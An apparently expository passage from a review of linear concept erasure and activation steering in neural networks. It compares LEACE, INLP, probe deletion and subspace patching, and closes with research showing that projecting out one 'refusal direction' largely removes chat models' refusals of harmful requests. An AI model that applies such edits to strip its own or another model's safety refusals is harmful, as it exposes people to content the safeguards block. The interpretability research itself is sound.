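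Suppose that in the example the task label covaries with the activation along (1, 1). The edit must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, and the only linear edit that does both maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Its mean squared change to the activation is 0.40, slightly more than LEACE's. LEACE would move (1, 1) to (0.8, 1) and weaken the task signal.

| Edit | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Directions removed | Average squared change |
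|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 1 | 0.36 |
| SPLINCE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | 0.40 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whichever of the first three edits was used. The choice of edit matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it nearly always does in steering, because frozen weights can't adapt to the edited activations.

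Results from Belrose and colleagues suggest that the choice of erasure method can matter a lot. They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models, using either LEACE or an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions but doesn't correct for the mean. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with the orthogonal projection. Predicting each token from its overall frequency gives a lower loss than the orthogonal projection, at 2.90. Erasing random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69. Language models need part-of-speech information, so some of the increase is the intended effect. But both methods erase the same linear information, so the extra 1.51 bits per byte with the orthogonal projection are probably unintended damage. The orthogonal projection raised the loss more than LEACE did in all seven models.

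Another approach is to separate the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 21.89 points on average, while leaving the concept about as detectable.

### Erasing with known labels

LEACE doesn't need to know which class an activation belongs to. If the label is available, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI, the research group where much of the work on LEACE took place, derives this "oracle" version in a blog post. For two classes it is a shift along the difference of means:

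h′ = h + (p − z)δ

where z is the activation's label, 0 or 1, and p is the fraction of examples labelled 1. With equally large classes, every activation moves half of δ towards the other class.

In the earlier example with class means of 10 and 14 and a total variance of 5, the oracle edit moves every activation by 2, so the average squared change is 4. LEACE has to set every activation to 12, which gives an average squared change of 5. The oracle edit makes a smaller change because it keeps the variation within each class.

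The oracle version's edit depends on the label, so it can leave subtle traces that a nonlinear classifier can use to recover the label. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the oracle version mainly for frozen models, which can't learn to use these traces.

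### Why the difference of means is the safest single shift

A fixed shift always acts along one direction, so the question for shifts is which vector to add. In another blog post, EleutherAI proves that the difference of means is the best choice in the worst case. The argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers have examples labelled for a two-class concept. The labels may contain errors, or they may describe something that is only correlated with the concept the model uses.
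2. The model reads its own version of the concept through a linear function, β·h + a. The researchers don't know β.
3. This function predicts the researchers' labels at least slightly better than a constant guess. The loss must be convex and must not rise as a score moves towards the correct class.
4. It follows that β·δ is positive. Otherwise the examples with the property would score no higher on average than those without it, and a constant guess would do at least as well.
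5. Adding a vector u of length 1 changes the model's reading by β·u. If u has any component at right angles to δ, some β that satisfies the third premise makes β·u negative, and the shift backfires. Only u = δ/‖δ‖ rules this out.

For example, let δ be (1, 0) and let the model read the concept along β = (1, −2), which is allowed because β·δ = 1. Shifting along δ changes the reading by 1. Shifting along (0.8, 0.6), which is fairly close to δ, changes it by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which is the wrong way.

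The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, because β·δ can be positive but tiny. It also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, and it doesn't cover side effects.

The result is best read as advice for someone who knows nothing about β beyond the third premise. If β were known, the most efficient shift would be along β. A method that learns about β by measuring how shifts change behaviour can therefore beat the difference of means. The optimised vector in Meek and colleagues' reward-hacking experiments may have done so.

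*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) justifies the difference of means under a stronger assumption, that every pair of contrasting examples differs by the same vector. In that case, averaging the differences recovers the vector exactly, while other common estimators often do not.

### Nonlinear traces

Two classes can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. If one class takes the values −1 and 1 and the other −3 and 3, both average zero, but the absolute value identifies the class. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender information, a small neural network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) constructs a similar case for LEACE, in which a curved boundary separates the classes after the edit.

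*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) measured the gap between linear classifiers and small neural networks on representations of face photographs from four image models. After LEACE, the linear classifiers had an AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new images, and the neural networks had 0.863 to 0.903. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

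This matters for steering because a model's later layers are nonlinear. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a vision model that continued training with LEACE applied at one layer. The class means became equal, but the classes still varied along different directions, and the next layer turned this difference back into one that a linear classifier could detect. The model's weights could change during this training, so the result is weaker evidence about frozen models.

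Nonlinear traces are a good reason to remove more than K − 1 directions. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder for nonlinear classifiers to recover as the edit kept fewer dimensions. But removing each extra dimension also removes whatever else the model stored there, and no theorem establishes how many removals are enough. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arise. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees.

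### New data and later layers

Linear erasure is also guaranteed only on the data used to fit the edit. In the face experiments, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem guarantees, and slightly more on new images from the same collection. He and colleagues show that the squared difference left between the class means, in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. An edit fitted on a few hundred prompts in a model with thousands of dimensions is therefore unreliable on new prompts, even similar ones. Prompts of a different kind could show a larger difference, which the theorem does not bound.

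A property erased at one layer can reappear at the next. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove a galaxy's spatial extent after the first block of a transformer trained on astronomical data. They could decode it again from the activations one layer later. In language models, later components compensate when researchers remove earlier ones, a related behaviour that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls self-repair.

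Belrose and colleagues deal with this by erasing the property at every layer in sequence. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the second layer, fit a new edit there, and repeat this for each later layer. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model could fail because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The K − 1 bound therefore applies to each layer separately, so a two-class property in a 32-layer model may need 32 different directions, one per layer.

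### Leakage within subgroups

A property can be erased overall and still be readable within every subgroup. Suppose that among nurses, women have the value 1 and men −1, and that among engineers the values are reversed. If all four groups are the same size, women and men both average zero, but anyone who knows a person's profession can still read their gender perfectly from the value.

He and colleagues prove that this kind of leakage is sometimes unavoidable. The covariance between activations and a property is the average covariance within subgroups plus a term from differences between subgroups. If the property is more common in one subgroup and the activations still distinguish the subgroups linearly, the second term isn't zero. Linear erasure sets the total to zero, so the average covariance within subgroups must be nonzero to cancel the second term.

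They therefore propose a version of LEACE that removes the difference of means within each subgroup. With two classes and two subgroups, this takes up to two directions instead of one. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the property to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. The two are strongly associated because chest tubes treat collapsed lungs.

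| AUROC on new patients | No edit | LEACE | Subgroup LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube within diagnosis groups, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube within diagnosis groups, linear or nonlinear classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

Both edits hid the chest tube about equally well within the diagnosis groups, but removing up to two directions damaged the task much less than removing one. LEACE removes a single direction, the overall difference of means, which here included much of the difference between patients with and without a collapsed lung. The subgroup version leaves that difference in place, so the chest tube can still be predicted from the diagnosis.

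In the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the overall benefit wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. For the third of pairs with the weakest association, the subgroup version damaged the task slightly more than LEACE did, by 0.0003 to 0.0009 in the part of the AUROC that compares people who differ in the hidden attribute. He and colleagues suggest that the second direction accounts for this extra damage.

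## Deleting one direction or many in small models

Erasure theory gives the number of directions an edit must remove before linear classifiers fail, but it doesn't show whether the model fails too. To test this, researchers delete directions while the model runs and measure what it can still do. Small models trained on one artificial task are convenient for this because researchers know exactly what the model has to compute.

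### Deleting a probe's direction

*Refit the Probe* trains models on three such tasks. In each, the model reads a sequence of symbols and gives a running result after every one:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (2 classes).
- Permutations: which order three objects are in, when each symbol swaps two of them or rotates all three (6 classes).
- Bracket depth: how many brackets are currently open, up to ten (11 classes).

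The paper compares a transformer with two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state from token to token) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Each model has four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and is trained on every task with four random seeds.

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Researchers often project out the probe's direction and measure how much worse the model does at its task. They usually take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

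Both readings assume that the deletion removed the property. *Refit the Probe* checks this by training a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On bracket depth, the deletion reduced models' task accuracy by close to a third, yet new probes could still decode the depth.

The paper explains this with a two-coordinate example. Suppose an activation stores a binary property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model fails at its task if later layers use the first coordinate, but does as well as before if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the activation still contains it.

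### Deleting many directions, with a random control

To remove more of the property, the paper uses INLP, with a limit of 100 of the 128 directions. The paper then deletes the whole subspace in the running model and reports the relative drop:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A relative drop of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing.

As a control, the paper also deletes a random subspace of the same rank at the same layer. Only damage beyond what this control causes counts as evidence about the property.

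| Relative drop, range over five architectures | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 INLP directions | 0.37–0.98 | 0.25–0.73 | 0.56–0.83 |
| 32 random directions | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.28 |
| All INLP directions | 0.46–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 | 0.70–0.93 |
| Equally many random directions | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.31–0.64 |

On parity and permutations, deleting a single probe direction reduced performance by only 0 to 4.9%. Deleting the full INLP subspace reduced it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by at most 0.039. Deleting only one direction would therefore have wrongly suggested that these models hardly use the information the probes detect. The single-direction figures are somewhat uncertain, though, because an appendix gives parity drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer,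 and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The larger deletions were often incomplete too, because in most combinations INLP reached its limit of 100 directions before probes fell to chance. On parity, the LSTM lost 97% of its advantage over guessing, but a new probe was still right 86% of the time. By the paper's own standard, this loss can't show that the LSTM needs parity information, because much of it remained.

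Mamba on parity is the only combination outside the 0.78–0.98 range, with an average drop of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds. With one seed, INLP needed only 23 directions to lower a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, and deleting them did not reduce the model's performance. The paper describes this model as solving the task even though no linear probe can read parity at that layer.

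It seems more likely that the probe missed something. The layer is the model's last, and normally only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow it. If so here, the output layer was a linear classifier that still worked on the edited activations. A very weak signal might be enough for the output layer but too weak for a probe trained with a penalty on large weights.

### When random deletion also does damage

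Deleting 100 random directions was itself destructive on the bracket-depth task. A likely reason is that counting open brackets requires a signal's size as well as its sign, and random deletion shrinks the signal. Random deletion usually preserves the sign, which is enough to tell odd from even.

*Refit the Probe* therefore compares the bracket results at 32 directions. Deleting the INLP subspace lowered the transformer's performance by 0.83, while deleting a random subspace lowered it by 0.04. The state-space models also show a wide gap. The evidence is weaker for the GRU (0.73 against 0.14) and the LSTM (0.57 against 0.28), because deleting 32 random directions already lowers their performance.

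The paper repeats the test on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two pretrained language models fine-tuned on the same tasks. Their activations have 768 dimensions, and INLP could delete up to 256 directions.

| Relative drop | INLP subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba-130M | 0.71 | 0.10 |

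Only 4 of these 16 runs brought probes down to chance. The paper calls the drops a lower bound on what complete erasure would cause. That is reasonable if erasure means running INLP for longer, but complete erasure with fewer, better-chosen directions might cause smaller drops.

In these pretrained models, deleting a probe's direction can also have little effect at the layer where the probe is most accurate. In Mamba-130M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0%, but deleting its direction there lowered the model's performance by only 0.7%. Deleting the probe direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46%.

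### How many of the directions were necessary

In the example h = (y, y), the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (1, 1). Projecting out that direction turns every activation into (0, 0), which removes y completely. INLP would need two directions if it started from the probe on the first coordinate.

Linearly erasing a variable with K classes at one layer takes at most K − 1 directions, which is one for parity, five for permutations and ten for bracket depth. In the small models, INLP removed between 66 and 100 directions on average. Deleting all K − 1 directions that a probe used didn't erase the variable. A new probe still recovered the first probe's accuracy, because a probe's directions generally don't span the differences between class means.

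*Refit the Probe* doesn't test the difference of means, so nobody knows how much accuracy these models would lose if it were deleted. On parity, though, deleting one direction at the last layer should be enough to disable the model. If a linear output layer follows, the choice between odd and even depends on the difference between two scores, which the model computes along a single direction. Deleting that direction would make the model give the same answer for every input, but deleting one direction at an earlier layer isn't guaranteed to do so.

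Better evidence comes from BERT. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the design that *Refit the Probe* uses, which is to erase a property with INLP and then measure the model's behaviour. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and tested how well the model still predicted words. One control deleted the same number of random directions. Another gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the output layer, to check whether losing the labels could account for the damage.

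Elazar and colleagues found that a probe can easily read a property from a model even when the model doesn't use it to predict words. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting the 36 directions involved left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting 738 directions for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, cut that accuracy from 94% to 7%. But deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so much of the damage had little to do with grammar.

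Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with edits based on class means. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, which runs from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class. The unedited model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

| Accuracy after deletion (%) | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
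|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Equally many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

All three methods brought probes close to or below the accuracy of guessing the most common class. But removing dependency labels with INLP lowered BERT's own accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 15 for mean projection and 7 for LEACE. Most of INLP's damage therefore came from directions it didn't need to remove. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 765 random directions leaves almost nothing, and INLP did less harm than the random control in two of the three cases. Deleting 41 or 45 random directions barely changed accuracy, so the smaller drops from mean projection and LEACE are much better evidence that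 BERT uses these properties.

Dependency labels looked like the most important property with INLP, but fine-grained parts of speech did with either of the other methods.

In two other papers, INLP also removes information other than its target. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) used INLP to remove the differences between types of verb from BERT, which then also lost the ability to tell verbs from other parts of speech. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructs a case where the first step of INLP deletes a feature the main task needs and leaves the target concept untouched.

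At least in BERT, then, dozens or hundreds of directions are needed largely because the directions being deleted are classifier directions. The same is probably true of the small models, but confirming it would require a run with class means.

### Dormant pathways

A change in behaviour can also mislead, because an edit may act through a part of the model that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace patching. Patching is a reset whose reference value comes from another prompt:

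h′ = h + P(h_source − h)

If patching a subspace makes the model behave as though it had been given the other prompt, researchers often conclude that the subspace carries the relevant information.

The paper's counterexample is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is the third coordinate plus twice the second. The first coordinate is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it could change the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

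Now we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, whose third coordinate is zero. The current input is 1 and the source input is 5.

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by 4/√2 along v.
2. Adding this difference along v gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the network had read the source input.

The disconnected coordinate supplies the difference between the inputs, and v transfers part of it to the dormant coordinate, which affects the output.

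Deletion can mislead in the same way. Projecting v out of (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 0 for every input. But deleting the plane of the first two coordinates, which contains v, leaves (0, 0, x), and the output is x again. Deleting more directions therefore does not always do more damage.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Their prompts name two people, such as Mary and John, then describe John giving something to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the intended output. They ran it once inside the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and once in the residual stream. The figures below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference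 remained.

| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the MLP's output weights map to zero, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Using more directions did not help, as the effect was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where most steering is done, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

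### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the toy network's third coordinate also fails the test for illusions, though everyone accepts that it really carries the signal. The output weights ignore part of that coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

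This figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along unit vectors, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) rescaled to length 1 gives 100% of the effect. The illusory direction v also scores 100% on the rescaled test. When a network has a single output, that output depends on only one direction, so any direction that affects it reduces to that one once the part with no effect is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its coordinates swaps the roles of the "illusory" and "faithful" directions.

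The objections to the GPT-2 result are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts in a factual recall experiment, so Wu and colleagues suspect overfitting. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as discoveries about a model's hidden structure.

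More recent work has examined how common dormant pathways are. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range, where they can trigger hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models to include pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. When these planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful DAS patches on a pronoun task worked mainly through the planted pathways.

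In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of a hidden pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but only when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their test often misses pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the true rates could be higher.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the training objective can inflate a direction's effect. They prove that the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the remaining directions has an opposing effect. So adding directions to a patched subspace can weaken the effect as well as strengthen it.

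This kind of inflation was common. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with the usual DAS objective moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole final activation did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole activation removed most of the excess. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

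Tanyel and Ayvaz tested replacements, not deletions or shifts, and don't try to settle whether such effects are illusions. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the difference of means has no such excess. A trained direction that works better than the difference of means may owe some of its advantage to pathways the model doesn't normally use. This possibility matters little if the goal is only to change the behaviour, but it weakens any inference about how many directions the model uses.

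## Language-model experiments that vary the number of directions

In BERT and the small models, researchers deleted directions to find out whether a model uses a particular piece of information. In chat models, they more often test how many directions it takes to control a behaviour, usually refusal. Refusal is a convenient test case because safety training makes it reliable and a judge can usually recognise it.

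### One direction for refusal

The best-known result is that one direction can be enough to control refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions and kept the one that worked best on held-out prompts. Projecting out that direction greatly reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as listing the benefits of yoga.

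Deleting the direction did little damage to scores on standard tests. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school maths changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

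They call their work an existence proof, not a careful study of how to find the best direction. They also say the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal itself. Because they edit one direction at a time, their results don't show whether a second direction would add anything.

One of their results suggested a limit to the edit. Llama 2's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt, the edited 7B model produced harmful content for 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without it. For the 70B model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Qwen models, which have a minimal system prompt, showed no such gap. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the prompt's wording fully explains the difference. Still, the pattern would make sense if a model can refuse because its instructions require it, as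 well as because it recognises a request as harmful.

### Measuring steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues test this distinction directly, and they vary k. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control it reliably. A behaviour has dimensionality t if two conditions hold:

1. Up to t, adding dimensions strengthens control, or at least doesn't weaken it.
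2. Beyond t, adding dimensions brings little or no improvement.

Both conditions must hold for shifts, which should produce the behaviour, and for projecting out, which should suppress it.

Their score is the share of responses that changed as intended and are also coherent. If a deletion stops refusals in 90 of 100 responses, but 30 of those 90 are gibberish, the score is 60%. The score can therefore fall as k rises, even while refusals become rarer, if more of the responses become incoherent.

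Wang and colleagues built two sets of 200 contrasting pairs:

- The safety set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. Activations come from the last token of the request.
- The general set pairs a refusal with a helpful answer to the same harmless request. Activations come from the last token of the response.

From each set they extracted subspaces with k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), at k = 1, 2, 3 and 5. They tested these on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested shifts on 50 harmless requests and deletion on four groups of 50 prompts: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

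### One direction for some refusals, and not five for others

Safety refusals appeared one-dimensional in both models. With directions from the safety set, shifts had nearly their full effect at k = 1. Deleting one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt told the model to refuse them. All three extraction methods worked on Qwen, but only k-means and SVD worked on Llama. PCA leaves out the average difference between the pairs, the direction that matters most for safety refusals. PCA can still recover this direction if some pairs differ along it much more than others, which may have happened on Qwen.

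The same subspaces did little to suppress refusals when the model was prompted to refuse every request, and directions from the general set didn't solve this either. On Llama, shifts with k-means improved as k rose to about 3, but deletion was ineffective on all four groups of prompts, even at k = 5. On Qwen, deletion changed how often the model refused but also made much of the text incoherent.

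Wang and colleagues report that Qwen's output began to lose coherence at k = 3 and k = 5, with directions from either set. One direction was already enough to control safety refusals, so the extra directions made the text less coherent without giving more control.

The experiment did not include deleting matched random subspaces as a comparison. Deleting three to five random directions would probably have done little harm, so the extracted directions more likely carried something the model needs for ordinary text. Some of the damage may also have come from setting the components along those directions to zero instead of to their usual values.

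### Whether the extraction missed the right directions

Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a richer geometry than safety refusal. But another possible explanation for the failure at k = 5 is that none of the five directions was the right one.

Only the deletions test how many dimensions matter, because a fixed shift acts along one direction whatever the value of k.

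One reason to doubt that the deletions removed the right subspace is that the activations came from the end of finished responses, when the model had already refused or complied. In the tests, it has to decide at the start. A direction that marks text as a refusal may not be the one that leads the model to refuse. The safety set doesn't have this problem, because its activations come from the end of the request.

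The studies also differ in their choice of layers. Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for shifts, but by default they deleted directions only in the middle third of the network, whereas Arditi and colleagues deleted their direction at every layer. When deletion stops after the middle third, an instruction to refuse is still in the prompt, and attention in the last third could draw on it again.

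The third reason comes from erasure theory. At k = 1, k-means gives the difference of means, and deleting that direction is enough for linear erasure at that layer, at least on the examples used to compute it. If the model still refuses, it is probably using something that this contrast doesn't capture linearly, and more directions from the same pairs may not help.

### How the choice of prompts changes the result

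Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, show how much the effect of deleting a direction can depend on the prompts used to compute it. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some kinds concern harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes, and others concern requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

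In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 for hate speech and crime, but only 0.13 for general safety refusals and incomplete requests. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt usually had cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

Adding almost any of the directions had the same effect of increasing refusals. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unedited model refused half of each. On Gemma, a strong shift along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% for both groups. The direction from incomplete requests raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 65% on Llama and had no clear effect on Qwen. The directions differed more at moderate strengths, where the safety directions took effect sooner.

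Deleting the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after one direction was deleted. The first two rows draw on the same dataset and differ mainly in how the researchers filtered the prompts.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts, first selection | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
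| Safety prompts, second selection | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds, average of five random draws | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

On Gemma, deleting one direction ended either almost none or three-quarters of the refusals, depending on the choice of prompts. The random draws also varied widely, from 16.8% to 63.8% on Qwen. In their main results, Joad and colleagues report 69.5% to 87.1% for the mixture, but their appendix gives those figures for other selections of prompts.

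Geometry suggests why deletion is much more sensitive than a shift to errors in the estimated direction. Suppose the model reads refusal along a direction u\*, and the estimated direction u has a cosine of c with it. Adding αu moves the activation by αc along u\*, so a larger α makes up for a poor estimate. If an activation of length s lies entirely along u\*, deleting u leaves a component of length s(1 − c²) along u\*. At c = 0.5, 75% of the signal remains, and deletion has no strength setting to correct for this.

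Using more directions can correct for an error in estimating u\*, the direction the model uses. Suppose that two estimates lie in the same plane as u\*, at 45 degrees on either side of it. Deleting either one leaves half the signal, but deleting both removes all of it. A deletion can therefore work better at k = 2 than at k = 1 even when the model uses only one direction. An improvement with k doesn't by itself show that a behaviour is multidimensional, and failure at k = 5 doesn't show that it needs more than five dimensions.

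Joad and colleagues also found evidence for Wang and colleagues' view. On Gemma, deleting the direction from the second selection ended 95.7% of refusals on safety and policy grounds, but only 25.0% of refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. The gap was smaller on Qwen (92.4% and 75.7%) and on Llama (64.5% and 53.3%). In a separate test on Gemma, deleting a safety direction left 34% to 45% of the non-safety refusals in place, compared with 75% in the first test, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Each of these edits deletes only one direction, so they don't show whether deleting several together would end the remaining refusals.

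Several directions are useful for controlling how a model refuses. On Gemma, adding the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made every refusal cite the model's own limitations. The direction from incomplete requests usually produced refusals based on the request being unclear, and the safety directions mostly produced refusals based on harm. These styles were less distinct on Llama.

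Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions merely reflected the prompts' topics by rewriting safety prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topics. With the direction from the rewritten prompts, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's limitations, up from 6. Two of their six rewritings had no such effect. One direction may be enough to control whether a model refuses, but controlling the reason it gives takes more than one, so the number needed depends partly on how precisely the researcher defines the behaviour.

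### Fifty-five directions for harmfulness

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 narrow kinds of harmful content, such as employment scams and racial hate, on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each probe distinguished 10 harmful prompts from 10 harmless ones. They then compared deleting all 55 probe directions with deleting only the dominant direction, which is the first singular vector of the 55.

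They argue that harmfulness is close to one-dimensional. They measure this by effective rank, the smallest number of singular vectors that accounts for a chosen share of the total squared length of the probe directions. At a share of 95%, the effective rank was 1 in all but one layer.

This measure can hide a lot of structure. Suppose that each of the 55 vectors is the sum of a shared part of length 5 and an individual part of length 1, with all the parts at right angles. The first singular vector then accounts for 96% of the total, so the effective rank is 1, although the vectors span 55 dimensions. The vectors should also have a large shared part here, because the probes all used harmless prompts from the same source as their baseline. Shah and colleagues also found that after deleting a probe's direction, they could train a new probe that was nearly as accurate (about 87% on average, compared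 with 90%).

The researchers tested the deletions on 100 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to judge the responses. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Deletion | Llama, safe responses | Llama, MMLU | Qwen2-7B, safe responses | Qwen2-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 directions | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
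| Dominant direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

Neither deletion had much effect, though Shah and colleagues take their similar results as support for low rank. With 100 requests, a difference of two percentage points is two responses, which is well within noise. Deleting all 55 directions also had no consistent effect on MMLU scores, lowering the score on Llama and raising it on Qwen.

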